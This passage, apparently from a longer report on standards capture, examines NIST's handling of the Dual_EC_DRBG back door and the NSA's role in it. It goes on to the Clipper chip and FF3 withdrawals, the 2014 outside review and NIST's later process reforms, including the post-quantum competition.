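Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q openly, as a second standard starting point, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that the significance of this had not been clear at the time.

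The Canadian company Certicom did see the danger. In January 2005 it applied for a patent that described both how to use the back door and how to avoid it. The two inventors, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, took part in the ANSI discussions but apparently did not report the problem there. Brown later wrote that he had tried to publicize it, "at first quietly", through the patent and a 2006 paper. Certicom is an awkward example of a consulted party because it had the knowledge the committee needed but also stood to earn money from the remedy.

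Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the issue with the X9 group in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices that used those points to pass NIST's validation, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

NIST could have replaced the points with new ones generated in a way that anyone could check, which Kelsey has called the obvious choice. But the editors kept the NSA's points and added an appendix on how to generate others. The appendix was nearly useless because SP 800-90, as quoted in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014), advised users to keep the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points" and required those points in any product that needed validation. Kelsey knows of no one who took the safer option of generating their own. A supplier that did so would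 have lost government customers, since federal agencies may buy only validated cryptographic products.

NIST's staff later explained to the panel on which Felten sat that the Defense Department was already using the method with the original points, and that they had thought a back door unlikely. At least one supplier had also built the points into a product. Kelsey gave a more personal explanation in a September 2013 email, *how could ECC params be subverted & other*. The generator was so slow that it seemed "a really weird place to put a backdoor". Kelsey could imagine another part of the government making a mistake, but had not expected it to give deliberately bad advice.

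### The warning about bias

The second problem was that the method's output was slightly biased, a flaw that could be identified without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper demonstrating the bias. He thought its practical effect was modest but considered the flaw unacceptable in a generator of this kind. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven published a stronger attack that an ordinary PC could carry out, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013).

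The papers arrived after the comment period closed on 1 February, but their lateness does not explain why NIST set them aside. NIST acted on two other late comments, one of them from Johnson on 31 March, and its editors were still changing the text in May.

Dropping more bits from each output would have removed the bias and closed the back door, though nobody had publicly pointed out the second effect. According to Felten, the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and urged NIST to keep the method as it was, and NIST agreed. Kelsey has since acknowledged, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that the bias violated NIST's own requirements for such generators.

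### From publication to the 2013 disclosures

NIST changed the generator in March 2007. SP 800-90 lets a program mix extra data, such as the time, into the generator's state, s, whenever it requests more bits. Under the 2006 text, this often disabled the back door, because the data altered s before the generator multiplied it by P, and the value the attacker had recovered no longer matched the generator's state. The 2007 text added another state update at the end of each request, before the next request's extra data was mixed in. An attacker could recover that updated state and then had only to guess the extra data.

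NIST's stated reason for the change was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected them more fully. In *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), Project Bullrun suggests that the NSA noticed the problem with its back door and persuaded NIST to repair it. It calls this a theory and asks NIST to publish the history of the change.

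That August, Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in an evening session of short talks at Crypto, the main annual conference in the field. They argued that the method's security depended on nobody knowing one number, and that outsiders could not tell whether the designer knew it. They stated on one slide that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC_DRBG under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the method. Most academic cryptographers assumed the method was defunct. Yet between July 2008 and March 2014 NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products that included it, according to the cr.yp.to blog's *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014).

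Cryptographers had also missed that RSA Security had made the method the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. A programmer who used the library without changing its settings got the NSA's generator. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that it is hard to tell exactly what RSA denies. He also accepts that the company could have chosen the method innocently, because it was in a NIST standard.

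On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a "SIGINT Enabling" (signals intelligence) programme whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw that the Microsoft researchers found. It also reported that the agency had written the standard and privately called the work of getting it through the international body "a challenge in finesse". The first reports did not name the method, but cryptographers recognised it from the description.

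NIST reopened SP 800-90 for comment within five days and advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the method in 2014.

### What is known about the NSA's intent

The NSA's actions are fairly well established. It supplied the method and the points, and asked NIST to keep both after hearing that the points could hide a back door. Johnson's email is good evidence that the NSA also blocked an open method of generating Q and told him not to discuss it. The leaked documents show that the agency was trying to weaken commercial encryption.

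Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d. As Bernstein and colleagues note, d is not public, and neither is any account of how the agency chose the points. The case for a deliberate back door therefore rests on inference. The agency had the opportunity and a motive, and it resisted each change that would have removed the danger without giving a convincing reason. The RSA contract, if Reuters reported it correctly, is further evidence, since few customers would otherwise choose such a slow generator.

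Another piece of circumstantial evidence is Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that made each side send more random data unencrypted. Eric Rescorla, a TLS specialist, and Margaret Salter of the NSA drafted it in 2008 at the Defense Department's request, and RSA offered it as an option in BSAFE. The stated reason in the draft was "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues say cryptographers don't commonly use that phrase and the draft doesn't explain it. In a typical TLS connection, the extra data would cut an attacker's work on Dual_EC_DRBG by a factor of about 65,000.

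Richard George, who worked at the NSA for 41 years and was a technical director there, has given the fullest defence. He told Physics World, for *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*, that the agency had never tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He said the NSA generated the points at random with the system it used for other government secrets, and that nobody there knows how the points are related. In a 2014 talk, he also said that the NSA had wanted the method for its own use, had expected no one else to adopt anything so slow, and had told NIST to let others choose their own points.

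Parts of this explanation are plausible. An agency that routinely generates secret numbers might well produce Q in the same way and see no need to prove it. When the patent office asked, the Defense Department also recommended against keeping Certicom's application secret. The application, which fully described the back door, became public five months later. One might expect an agency that badly wanted to hide the flaw to object to publication, although a secrecy order could have drawn attention to the flaw.

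But George was repeating what others had said about how the points were made. The defence also does not explain Johnson's instruction to keep quiet, and the claim that nobody else would use the method is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. In the same 2014 talk, George challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice, and said that nobody had. Shumow and Ferguson had recovered the generator's state in this way in 2007, and Bernstein and colleagues had posted their attacks on TLS the month before the talk.

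Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in a mathematical journal that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers discovered the possible back door, and called its failure to do so regrettable. The mathematician Peter Woit observes in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that Wertheimer did not explain how the agency had chosen P and Q, and says that the NSA refused to cooperate when NIST looked into the question.

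NIST's defence is stronger than the NSA's. Donna Dodson, its chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World that NIST had not known of a back door before September 2013 and in 2014 still did not know whether one existed. Felten criticised NIST's judgment severely but believed that it had acted in good faith. NIST staff admitted that they had asked whether the method had a back door, when they should have asked whether it could have one. Kelsey lists further causes: the drafting group was insular and played down outside comments, someone on the X9 committee championed the method, and NIST kept poor records.

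Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. That seems right, and no later publication explains the agency's conduct better.

### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with an account of the public interest. That is fairly easy to give here, because SP 800-90 existed to protect its users' information, and a random-bit generator that an outsider can predict does not do that. Dual_EC_DRBG's back door depended on a 78-digit number, and a foreign agency or a criminal who stole it could have read the same traffic as the NSA. The defence that the public gained more from the intelligence than it lost would at least be arguable if only the NSA could ever have used the back door.

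The second part requires a shift away from that interest. NIST broke its own requirements by publishing a biased generator. It also recommended points of unknown origin and refused to validate products that used safer ones. Kelsey accepts that the method should not have been in either standard in that form. All this would be true even if the NSA had never known d. The damage to the publication as a whole was limited, because the other three methods were not under suspicion, so careful users could choose one of them. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that looks like weak capture, although a company that kept BSAFE's default settings was much worse off than those users.

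The third part concerns the NSA's action and intent. The NSA clearly intervened, and did so repeatedly, over the points, over the bias, and in insisting on validation for existing devices. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist who could contradict the NSA, so the NSA's advice plausibly decided the outcome. Intent is probable but unproved. On the present evidence, the Dual_EC_DRBG standard was probably a case of capture by a public agency, with NIST as an unwitting participant.

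If George's account is true, NIST erred in deferring to an adviser that had been careless about how its advice would look. In 2006 NIST could not have distinguished a careless adviser from a deceptive one, but it did not need to. As Felten points out, it could have used the procedure in its own appendix to generate new points in a public ceremony, and then what the NSA knew would not have mattered.

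## Withdrawal of a standard after doubts about its design

NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG although nobody outside the NSA had shown that the agency could predict its output. A standard-setting body in that position has to decide how much doubt justifies withdrawing a standard. People who use the standard then have to work out what the decision means for products they already own.

### What withdrawal means

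Withdrawal ends a body's approval of a standard, or of part of one. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) states that federal agencies "will no longer be required to comply" with the six standards. NIST kept references to the old texts on its website, and the notice did not require anyone to remove products built to those standards.

A revision replaces a standard with a newer edition, which may keep, change or drop any method in the old one. Deprecation leaves a method approved but discourages its use, usually because the standards body expects to remove it later. A body that needs to act quickly can issue a warning against use, which advises people to stop at once while it decides what to do with the approved standard.

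These actions overlap. NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG by issuing a revision, without the method, of the publication that contained it, known since 2012 as SP 800-90A. It never withdrew the whole publication. NIST also uses "withdrawal" when one draft replaces another. The cover sheet of *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2019), a draft on encryption, lists the day the next draft came out as its "withdrawal date".

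### From warning to removal, 2013 to 2015

In its September 2013 bulletin, NIST (2013) "strongly" recommended that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG "pending the resolution of the security concerns". It reopened SP 800-90A as a draft for comment until 6 November and acknowledged that SP 800-90A had not described where the default points came from.

On 21 April 2014 NIST published a draft of the standard without Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST (2014) cited "its own evaluation" and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". It told suppliers to switch to one of the three remaining methods without waiting for the final text, and told buyers to ask their suppliers whether a product relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST published another draft in November and completed the revision in June 2015, 21 months after the warning. Even then, it referred only to concerns that the method "might contain a weakness".

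NIST could have acted much earlier. Gjøsteen demonstrated the bias in March 2006, and in August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson presented an attack that made a hidden weakness plausible. NIST acted only after newspaper reports had undermined public confidence.

Withdrawing a standard is easiest to defend when its design has a proven flaw, because anyone can check the proof. But flaws vary in importance, and a revision can often fix them. The bias was easy to remove, so it was a good reason to change the method before publication but a weaker reason to withdraw the method altogether.

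It makes less sense to demand proof of a hidden weakness. Shumow and Ferguson had already proved that whoever chose the points could have kept a back door. The only open question was whether somebody had, and the NSA held the evidence for that, so NIST would have learned nothing by waiting. Without accusing anyone, NIST could have asked the NSA to show that nobody knew the secret number, and removed or replaced the points when it got no adequate answer.

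Acting on lost confidence can also be reasonable. A security standard protects people only if they use it, and suppliers will avoid a method that their customers distrust, whether or not the distrust is fair. But the public can be wrong, as many people were when they suspected the NSA of sabotaging the Data Encryption Standard. A company may also encourage doubts about a rival's method because it wants its own adopted. If a body withdraws standards whenever enough people complain, it gives companies another way to capture those standards. Lost confidence is therefore a good reason to open a review, but the review should decide what happens to the standard.

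### How many products contained the method

Published counts of the affected products differ, mostly because they measure different things. Route Fifty looked at NIST's list of validated implementations as of 30 August 2013. Of 401 entries for the methods in SP 800-90, 66 included Dual_EC_DRBG, and only six of those offered no other method.

The 73 certificates that the cr.yp.to blog counted cover a longer period, from July 2008 to March 2014, which could explain the extra seven. If so, NIST kept validating products containing the method for months after advising against its use. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reported that "approximately 70 government vendors" were still using the method in September 2013. That figure is so close to the others that it probably also refers to entries on the list. One company can have several entries, so the number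 of vendors was probably lower.

Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* mentions "hundreds" of certified implementations. That count is hard to reconcile with the lower figures unless it includes products built around someone else's certified module, or entries for the other methods in SP 800-90.

None of these figures measures how many people relied on the method. NIST pointed out that most of the listed modules contained more than one generator and might use another by default. But a single entry for a library such as RSA's BSAFE could stand for many products made by other companies.

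### Products that outlived the standard

Removing Dual_EC_DRBG from NIST's draft standard did not remove it from existing software. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014), published in the same month as the draft, gave the full results of the attacks that Bernstein and colleagues later summarised. The researchers attacked RSA's two libraries and also SChannel, the TLS software in Windows. Once they had substituted their own points for the standard's, breaking a connection took between one and three hours at worst. SChannel omitted a calculation that the standard required, which made the attack slightly faster. OpenSSL's version had passed certification even though a bug stopped it from running. Neither SChannel nor OpenSSL used the method by default, so their users were at risk only if somebody had chosen it and, in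 OpenSSL's case, repaired the bug.

Checkoway and colleagues also recovered the long-term keys with which some servers prove their identity. If the owner of such a server replaced the generator but not the key, an attacker could still impersonate the server. A new generator also could not protect traffic that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

The worst known case became public six months after the final revision, on 17 December 2015, when Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt the private connections (VPNs) that the firewalls protected. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software.

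Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG in October 2008, 14 months after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, which Kelsey had thought nobody did, but it has never explained how it generated that Q. Juniper also meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers from an attacker, but a programming error prevented this. The two generators shared a counter, and the first left it at the value that marked the end of the second's run, so the program always skipped the second generator.

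The same release increased the length of a random value from 20 bytes to 32. The firewall sends this value unencrypted at the start of a connection. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state, so from then on, anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's Q could read some of its customers' traffic.

In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. The firewalls worked as before, and no test of their output could have revealed the change, but now it was presumably the intruders who could read the traffic. To check that such an attack was practical, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q, and decrypted three differently configured VPN connections using only recorded traffic from each.

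After NIST's warning in 2013, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS "should not be vulnerable" because it used Juniper's own points and a second generator. Both reasons were false by then. When Juniper discovered the intrusion two years later, its first repair only restored the original value of Q, one of those points. Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after the press had reported the researchers' findings.

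NIST could not have prevented the break-in, but if it had withdrawn the method in 2007, Juniper would have had much less reason to adopt it the following year, and the intruders would have had to make far more conspicuous changes. Certification did not help either, because the laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS certified it with the second generator and did not notice that this generator never ran.

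### The Clipper chip: a proven flaw and a late withdrawal

The NSA also designed the system in NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), better known by the name of its first product, the Clipper chip. This time the government announced the back door. The chip encrypted telephone calls and data with a classified cipher called Skipjack, and two escrow agents each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the conversation. The NSA kept the specifications secret. The standard was voluntary.

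To make this work, each chip sent a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, at the start of a conversation. The block contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the conversation's key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it could not read the encrypted key in the block, so it could check the block's validity only by its checksum.

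Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, saw that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a program could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The two users would then have the full strength of Skipjack, but investigators could not recover the key from the block. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls testing this attack on a card that the NSA had lent him, with permission to publish his findings. He circulated a paper in April 1994, two months after NIST issued the standard, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

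NIST kept the standard and gave its reasons in June, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversation to eavesdroppers, and that Blaze himself had written in his draft that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a telephone call. It also said that criminals could more easily buy other encryption equipment or encrypt their messages a second time. According to NIST, government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the wiretap feature, and had accepted this as a compromise between cost, complexity and risk.

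This was a fair defence on users' privacy, and it worked well for telephone calls. It was weaker for data, because a half-hour wait matters much less to someone sending a file, and the card Blaze tested was meant for email. The standard was also partly intended to guarantee that authorised officials could decrypt messages, and Blaze had shown that it could not. Whether the flaw justified withdrawal depended on whether one cared about users' privacy or officials' access.

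The key escrow system failed in the market before the government abandoned it. Only AT&T built a full product around it, and the government had promised to buy a large number of units. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. The government had given up on the system by the end of the 1990s.

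NIST did not withdraw the standard until 19 October 2015. Its *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) gave as the reason that the government no longer approved Skipjack, and did not mention Blaze's finding. Only one organisation, from industry, sent comments, which supported withdrawal and mentioned both vulnerabilities and the possible misuse of escrowed keys. The delay probably did little harm because hardly anyone was still using the system, but it shows that a standard may stay on an approved list whether or not anyone still believes in it.

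### FF3: an industry design that NIST tried to repair

FF3 came from industry, and nobody has suggested that its weakness was deliberate. Eric Brier, Thomas Peyrin and Jacques Stern designed it. It is a method of format-preserving encryption, which turns a nine-digit social security number, for example, into another nine-digit number. This lets the owner of an old database encrypt a field without rebuilding the database to hold longer entries. NIST approved FF3 in March 2016, along with a similar method called FF1.

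In January 2017 Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay presented an attack on FF3, after warning NIST in advance. By April, NIST's *Recent Cryptanalysis of FF3* (2017) had told users that the method was "no longer suitable" for general use. It also helped them judge their risk by explaining that an attacker would need the encrypted forms of a large share of all possible inputs, most of them chosen by the attacker as the attack went on. For nine-digit numbers, the attack would then take about 2⁷⁵ steps, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ NIST had intended but possibly still too many to be practical. Many attackers might be able to carry it out on six-digit numbers, the length FF3 was designed to encrypt in credit card numbers.

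NIST said it would either repair FF3 or withdraw it, and tried to repair it first. The attack exploited the tweak, a second input that need not be secret and varies the encryption from one record to the next. Durak and Vaudenay suggested shortening the tweak from 64 bits to 48. After consulting them, FF3's designers settled on 56 bits, and NIST included this version, FF3-1, in a draft in February 2019. Hoang, Miller and Trieu (2019) cut the work needed to break the original FF3 on six-digit PINs about a millionfold, from about 2⁵⁰ operations to 2³⁰, in *Attacks Only Get Better*.

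Another researcher, Tim Beyne, then found a weakness that also affected the repaired version. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), a second draft dated 3 February 2025, dropped FF3 altogether. Because this is only a draft, the 2016 text stands until NIST issues a final revision.

Trying to repair FF3 was reasonable in 2017, when the researchers who had broken it were proposing a simple fix. Withdrawing it also left NIST with only one approved method of this kind, FF1. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) pointed this out and asked for a competition to find others. If somebody breaks FF1, owners of old databases will have no approved replacement.

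### When to warn and when to withdraw

| Design | Proposed by | Problem found by | Time from finding to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA | Gjøsteen (bias, 2006); Shumow and Ferguson (possible back door, presented 2007) | 9 years from the first finding |
| Escrowed Encryption Standard | NSA | Blaze (1994) | 21 years |
| FF3 | Brier, Peyrin and Stern | Durak and Vaudenay (2017); later Beyne | 8 years, to removal from a draft |

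In all three cases, outsiders published the problem and NIST took years to finish removing the design. The delay before the first warning matters more to users. It was about three months for FF3 and more than six years for Dual_EC_DRBG, counting from Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST knew of an attack both times. It told FF3 users what the attack required and how much work it would take, but in 2007 it responded to the Dual_EC_DRBG attack by saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

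A body can therefore set a lower threshold for a warning than for withdrawal. A credible attack, or a supplier's refusal to explain a constant, seems enough for a warning. Withdrawal can wait for a review, preferably one with a deadline, which NIST's 2013 warning did not set. But a warning may be enough to end a method's use, because few suppliers will go back to a method that NIST has told everyone to stop using, even if the review clears it.

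Withdrawing a sound standard by mistake burdens its users. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* says that replacing an algorithm "is costly, takes time, raises interoperability issues, and disrupts operations". Users may also move to a method that fewer people have examined. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. Dual_EC_DRBG was slow, and 60 of the 66 listed implementations already contained another approved generator, so NIST could have withdrawn it in 2007 on suspicion alone with little disruption, even if the NSA was innocent. If the same suspicion fell on the only approved method of its kind, NIST would have reason to look for a replacement first, unless the danger was immediate.

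Notice of a withdrawal has to reach people who do not know they use the method. NIST relied on buyers to ask their suppliers, which works only if the suppliers understand their own products. A NetScreen customer who asked Juniper in 2014 would probably have received the assurance Juniper gave in October 2013.

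## Independent capacity and open review: what NIST changed after 2014

In February 2014, two months before NIST published the draft that dropped Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked for an outside review of how the agency writes cryptographic standards. He assigned the review to a standing group of advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which recruited a panel of seven experts. In July the committee published the experts' reports along with its own recommendations.

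### The 2014 review

NIST staff helped set up the panel that would evaluate the agency. Its members were Vint Cerf of Google, Edward Felten of Princeton, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ron Rivest of MIT and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute. Rivest and Preneel are leading academic cryptographers. Lipner and Richey made clear that they were not writing as cryptographers. Schrotter's employer accredits X9, the committee whose draft standard had first included Dual_EC_DRBG. When the panel asked whether anyone from the NSA would attend its one-day meeting in May, NIST contacted the NSA, but it sent nobody.

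Before and during that meeting, NIST gave the panel summaries of 24 publications, its 1989 and 2010 agreements with the NSA, and a long account by John Kelsey of what had gone wrong. Cerf wrote that the panel had "completely open access" to documents. But Preneel, Rivest and Richey all said they had worked without the original emails and drafting records, some of which the NSA was still reviewing for release. NIST had not done a formal internal investigation, so the panel relied heavily on what NIST's staff told it.

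NIST told the members that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not let them write a joint report, so each wrote separately, and their conclusions differed. Rivest thought it "almost certain" that the standard contained a back door for the NSA. Lipner saw "no clear signs" that either agency had deliberately undermined it. Cerf thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves. Preneel called NIST negligent and said that, without the original documents, he could not tell whether it had also been complicit.

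### Advice that an agency can refuse

The committee's central recommendation was that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". An agency that can do this has independent technical capacity. Someone at the agency must understand the advice well enough to find a fault in it, and have the time to look for one and the authority to act on it, though the agency doesn't need to know as much as its adviser.

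NIST had been short of cryptographers, staff time and outside review. Rivest counted "just a handful of cryptographers" on its staff and proposed at least two for every cryptographic standard, or about 40 to begin with. Felten reported that the staff had been dividing their time among too many projects. Preneel wanted NIST to hire more people and also to publish fewer standards, because outside researchers could not keep up with the drafts either.

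The problem of authority went back to the 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA, which set up a working group, with half its members from each agency, to review NIST's security techniques before they were made public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved. Felten thought the NSA might have read this as giving it a veto. The 2010 agreement dropped the escalation procedure but kept the review before publication. Lipner also wrote that NIST's staff should not defer to NSA colleagues in everyday work because of rank, experience or friendship.

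Being able to assess advice matters even when the advice is good. The NSA designed NIST's first secure hash function and then strengthened it with a small change. According to Rivest, the NSA never published its reason for the change, and it is unclear whether anyone at NIST knew it. NIST was right to accept the change, but if nobody there understood it, NIST was trusting the NSA just as it later did over Dual_EC_DRBG.

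The committee said NIST could assess advice itself or get outside cryptographers to help. Outsiders are cheaper and far more numerous, and they have no reason to protect NIST. Richey suggested paying some of them, since volunteers might not have time to review everything. Lipner thought visiting experts should supplement, not replace, a strong permanent staff. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG supports his view, because outsiders found both of its problems for free and NIST still kept it.

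Preneel went further and said that, ideally, the law should no longer require NIST to coordinate with the NSA. Route Fifty reported in July 2014 that an amendment in Congress would remove the duty but leave NIST free to consult the agency, but the duty survived. There is a reasonable case for keeping it, because the NSA knows more about cryptography than any other part of the government, and classified systems use many of NIST's methods. The requirement also does little harm as long as NIST can refuse the NSA's advice.

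### What NIST adopted

In its 2015 response to the committee, NIST accepted most of the recommendations on procedure, said it had directed another $6 million to its cryptographic work, and promised to revise its agreement with the NSA. It turned down some technical requests, including Felten's request that it consider reopening its approval of two methods for encrypting keys, which had no published proof of security. NIST answered that researchers had analysed the methods well and found no practical attack.

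NIST's final process document, NIST IR 7977, followed in March 2016. It lists nine principles, among them transparency, integrity and technical merit. Its specific commitments are more useful:

- **Authorship.** NIST names the authors of its standards. If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST names that agency, even where the law forbids naming the individuals.
- **Constants.** The specification of a new algorithm explains where any constants came from.
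- **Comments.** NIST posts and answers the comments it receives on drafts, including those from other agencies, within legal limits on disclosure. It explains every substantive change.
- **Review.** NIST reviews its binding standards at least every five years and gives each guideline a review date when it publishes it.

If the first two changes had been in force in 2006, NIST would have had to credit the NSA as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG and explain where the points P and Q came from. The third would have required NIST to answer Gjøsteen's paper on bias, if the paper had arrived in time for the comment period.

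NIST left out some of the stricter proposals. Rivest wanted all of NIST's communications with the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Under IR 7977, technical staff from the two agencies still meet every month, and both agencies normally review any request for records of their joint work. Richey suggested that parties with a conflict of interest might take no part in final decisions on material they had supplied. IR 7977 commits NIST only to "avoid or appropriately manage" such conflicts. In 2015 NIST also said it was setting up an appeals mechanism, limited to whether it had followed its own process, but the final document does not mention one. An outsider who thinks NIST has broken these rules can complain, but IR 7977 provides no way to enforce them.

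Several of the panel's members recommended open competitions. NIST had used them to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard and a newer hash function, SHA-3, and cryptographers trusted both results. In the process IR 7977 describes, NIST publishes its criteria, anyone in the world may submit a design, and researchers try to break the candidates over several rounds. After each round, NIST publishes a report explaining which designs it has kept. IR 7977 also says that competitions are slow and expensive, so NIST will use them mainly where experts do not yet agree on the best approach.

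### The post-quantum competition

The first large test of these rules began in December 2016, when NIST asked for replacements for the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. A big enough quantum computer could break those methods. NIST wanted new ways for two computers to agree on a secret key, and new methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It avoided calling the project a competition, partly because it expected to approve several methods, but ran it much like one.

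| Date | Decision | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Accepted for the first round | 69 of 82 submissions |
| January 2019 | Moved to the second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Moved to the third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Kept for a fourth round | 4 |
| March 2025 | Chosen from the fourth round | 1 |

Two of the designs that got furthest then failed badly. Rainbow, a signature method, was a finalist when Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack in February 2022 that recovered a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, as one of four candidates for the fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

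NIST never approved either design. On 13 August 2024 it issued its first three post-quantum standards. FIPS 203 is based on Kyber, a method for agreeing on keys, and FIPS 204 and 205 are based on the signature methods Dilithium and SPHINCS+. NIST left the fourth method it had chosen, Falcon, for a later standard.

This was a real improvement on 2006. Outsiders had years to attack complete public designs, and NIST acted on what they found. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote in his second records request, posted on MuckRock as *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, that public review had found security flaws in dozens of submissions. Coming from one of NIST's harshest critics, this is good evidence that the review worked.

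But SIKE survived three rounds and nearly five years of public scrutiny. If NIST had chosen it in 2022, the attack would have broken a method that NIST had just promised to standardise. Open review finds the flaws that outsiders look for and know how to find, and the lack of a published attack doesn't show whether an intelligence agency has one. The best protection is a second method based on different mathematics, as Rivest recommended in 2014. NIST followed this advice in March 2025 when it chose HQC as a backup for Kyber.

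The public could try to break the designs but could not see how NIST chose between them. By 2022 several candidates remained unbroken, and the choice depended on NIST's judgments about speed, key size and how much attacks might improve. Bernstein's complaints are mostly about this selection stage.

### The dispute over the NSA's role

Bernstein, who coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" and writes the cr.yp.to blog, helped design SPHINCS+, which NIST chose, and two unsuccessful rivals to Kyber. This gives him an interest in the result, but he also knows the subject better than almost anyone.

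In March 2022 Bernstein asked NIST for its records of the project under the Freedom of Information Act, as *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (Bernstein, 2022) describes. He sued that August, after NIST had missed its deadlines, and the first records arrived in September. He asked for newer records in January 2023 and sued again in October. The docket of the second case, *Bernstein v. National Institute of Standards and Technology et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), shows that the government planned to release those records in stages as it finished consulting other agencies. Up to July 2024 the docket contains scheduling orders and status reports but no ruling on whether NIST broke the law. The government was still handing over records in the two cases in November 2025.

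Bernstein summarizes the results on a web page called *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*. He says that the email address for what NIST publicly called its "Post Quantum Cryptography Team" had more members from the NSA than from NIST, and he names eleven of them. The two agencies met often. In February 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document praising designs based on mathematical problems about lattices, a family that includes Kyber.

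Bernstein's most specific example concerns NewHope, a lattice design that NIST dropped in favour of Kyber. One of NIST's published reasons was that, technically, NewHope's security is "never better than that of KYBER". He says that Morgan Stern of the NSA had supplied almost the same words, and that the argument is wrong.

NIST had acknowledged some of this contact. Bernstein (2023) quotes slides from a public talk in September 2020 by Dustin Moody, who led the project. The slides listed the NSA among those who had given feedback and stated that NIST kept "everyone out of our internal standardization meetings and the decision process". Bernstein says NIST also described the NSA's role that year as reviewing NIST's report and providing minor editorial comments.

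Some of Bernstein's evidence is weaker than it sounds. People can receive a team's email without having a say in its decisions, and IR 7977 had announced the monthly meetings. The NewHope sentence is stronger evidence. If Stern wrote it, the NSA went beyond editing and supplied part of NIST's stated reason for rejecting a candidate. IR 7977 says NIST will acknowledge other agencies' comments at any stage of development, including those made in the monthly meetings. Its authorship rules cover standards and guidelines, and NIST might answer that a progress report is neither. But a reader of the report would still have wanted to know where the argument came from.

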